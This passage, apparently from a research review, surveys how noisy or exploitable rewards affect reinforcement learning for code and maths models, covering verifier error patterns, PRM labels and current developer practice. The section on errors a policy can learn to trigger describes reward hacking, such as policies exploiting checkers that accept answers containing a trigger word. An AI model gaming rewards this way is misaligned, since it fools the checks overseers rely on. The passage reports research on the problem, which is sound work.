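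Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks and found the predicted change of direction at J = 0. Their theory also predicts that noisy training eventually catches up with clean training, but a real training run can end before that happens. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when the noise was mostly false negatives and 14.6 when it was mostly false positives.

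The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained two models on MBPP and flipped 10% of the test results in four ways. The reward was the share of tests passed, and each training step compared a group of programs for the same task. The table gives the best score on 90 validation problems, graded without flipped results.

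| What each error flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One result for one program | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors shared by the whole group did less damage than errors in single programs. Flipping every result in a group reverses its advantages, so with an error rate of 10% the average update still points the right way, at 80% of its normal size. Errors in single programs change which programs look better than the others in their group. When all eight programs in a group fail every test, an error that flips the whole group leaves their rewards equal, so their advantages are still zero. If errors flip each program's result separately at the same 10% rate, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong program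 is marked correct, and the policy learns to imitate it.

Group errors lowered Qwen's score by about 2 points at a rate of 30%, and by much more at rates of 40% and above. Most rows in the table come from one or two training runs, so small differences between them mean little.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. Training reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The judges differed in both the number and kind of errors they made, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

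### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A PRM gives the same text the same score every time, so its errors recur on the same text instead of averaging out as random errors tend to. Random mistakes in its training labels mostly narrow its range of scores, but a consistent mistake, such as labelling an incorrect starting value of 0 as correct, teaches the PRM to keep rewarding that bug.

Rewarding incorrect programs doesn't always make the policy much worse. Zhang trained one set of policies on MBPP's weak original tests and another on the stronger extra tests, with everything else equal. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the policies trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on new problems, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests didn't grow during training. Zhang concludes that the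 weak tests rewarded mistakes the model already made, without teaching it to exploit the tests. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so a stronger policy or longer training might give a different result.

Wrong labels do severe damage when one simple trick gets wrong answers accepted on every problem. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker also accepted wrong answers that had a particular feature. When the feature was the word "python", the share of problems solved fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. When the feature was opening with "Certainly", the share stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a feature that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much reward the trick earned compared with honest attempts, multiplied by how often the policy used the trick at the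 start.

If a code PRM overrates comments, any policy can exploit this by writing them on any task. A wrong starting value in one type of function is closer to Zhang's case, because it earns reward on few tasks.

Learned reward models seem especially easy to exploit. In one mathematics experiment in the survey, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with a PRM's score as its outcome reward fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on GSM8K. In another, a policy lost 43% of the reward it had gained from a PRM when researchers rephrased its answers. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the type of error matters more than the error rate. They also warn that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and that most of the tasks were mathematical.

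### Errors on single lines

No one appears to have published an experiment that adds a known amount of noise to line labels for code, trains a PRM on them and measures the resulting policy. Two results come close.

In *BoostAPR*, labels taken directly from stack traces agreed with people 82% of the time, compared with 64% for labels from a rougher rule. Splitting the reward by line added 3.6 points on bugs like those labelled from stack traces and 1.1 points on bugs like those labelled by the rougher rule. Better labels may explain the difference, but bugs with a clear stack trace may also be easier to fix.

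Three of Dai and colleagues' four data selections led to slightly worse policies than training without a PRM, so a PRM trained on enough bad labels may be worse than none. But the selections also differed in size and in the mix of programs, so label errors may not be the only cause.

A direct test would corrupt two copies of a set of human-checked labels. In one copy, a tenth of the labels would be flipped at random. In the other, the same number would be made wrong by marking the first error later than it occurs, as happens when completions repair a bug. Training a PRM on each copy, and a policy with each PRM, would show whether late labels do more damage than random ones.

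### What developers use now

Research on reinforcement learning for code has mostly moved towards outcome rewards. Gupta and Joshi wrote in October 2026 that most open reasoning models rely on rewards from answer checks and unit tests. Fan and colleagues also say that existing methods for code rely mainly on outcomes such as test results. Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, an influential open model from 2025, listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts.

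These accounts cover published research and open models, so they don't show how developers train the strongest closed models. A developer could use line-level rewards without saying so.

The change of algorithm has also removed one use for a PRM, which was to initialise the value function. GRPO and similar methods compare each program with others for the same task, so they don't need a value function, and this saves memory. Cheng and colleagues found that a learned value function made the model's calculations take about 30% longer. A developer who adds a PRM to GRPO must either put it in the reward, where its errors are harder to correct, or use it to divide the credit.

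Process rewards are still used mainly in combination with test results, as in *BoostAPR* and ReCode. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists other examples, including o1-Coder for general programming and Reward-SQL for database queries.
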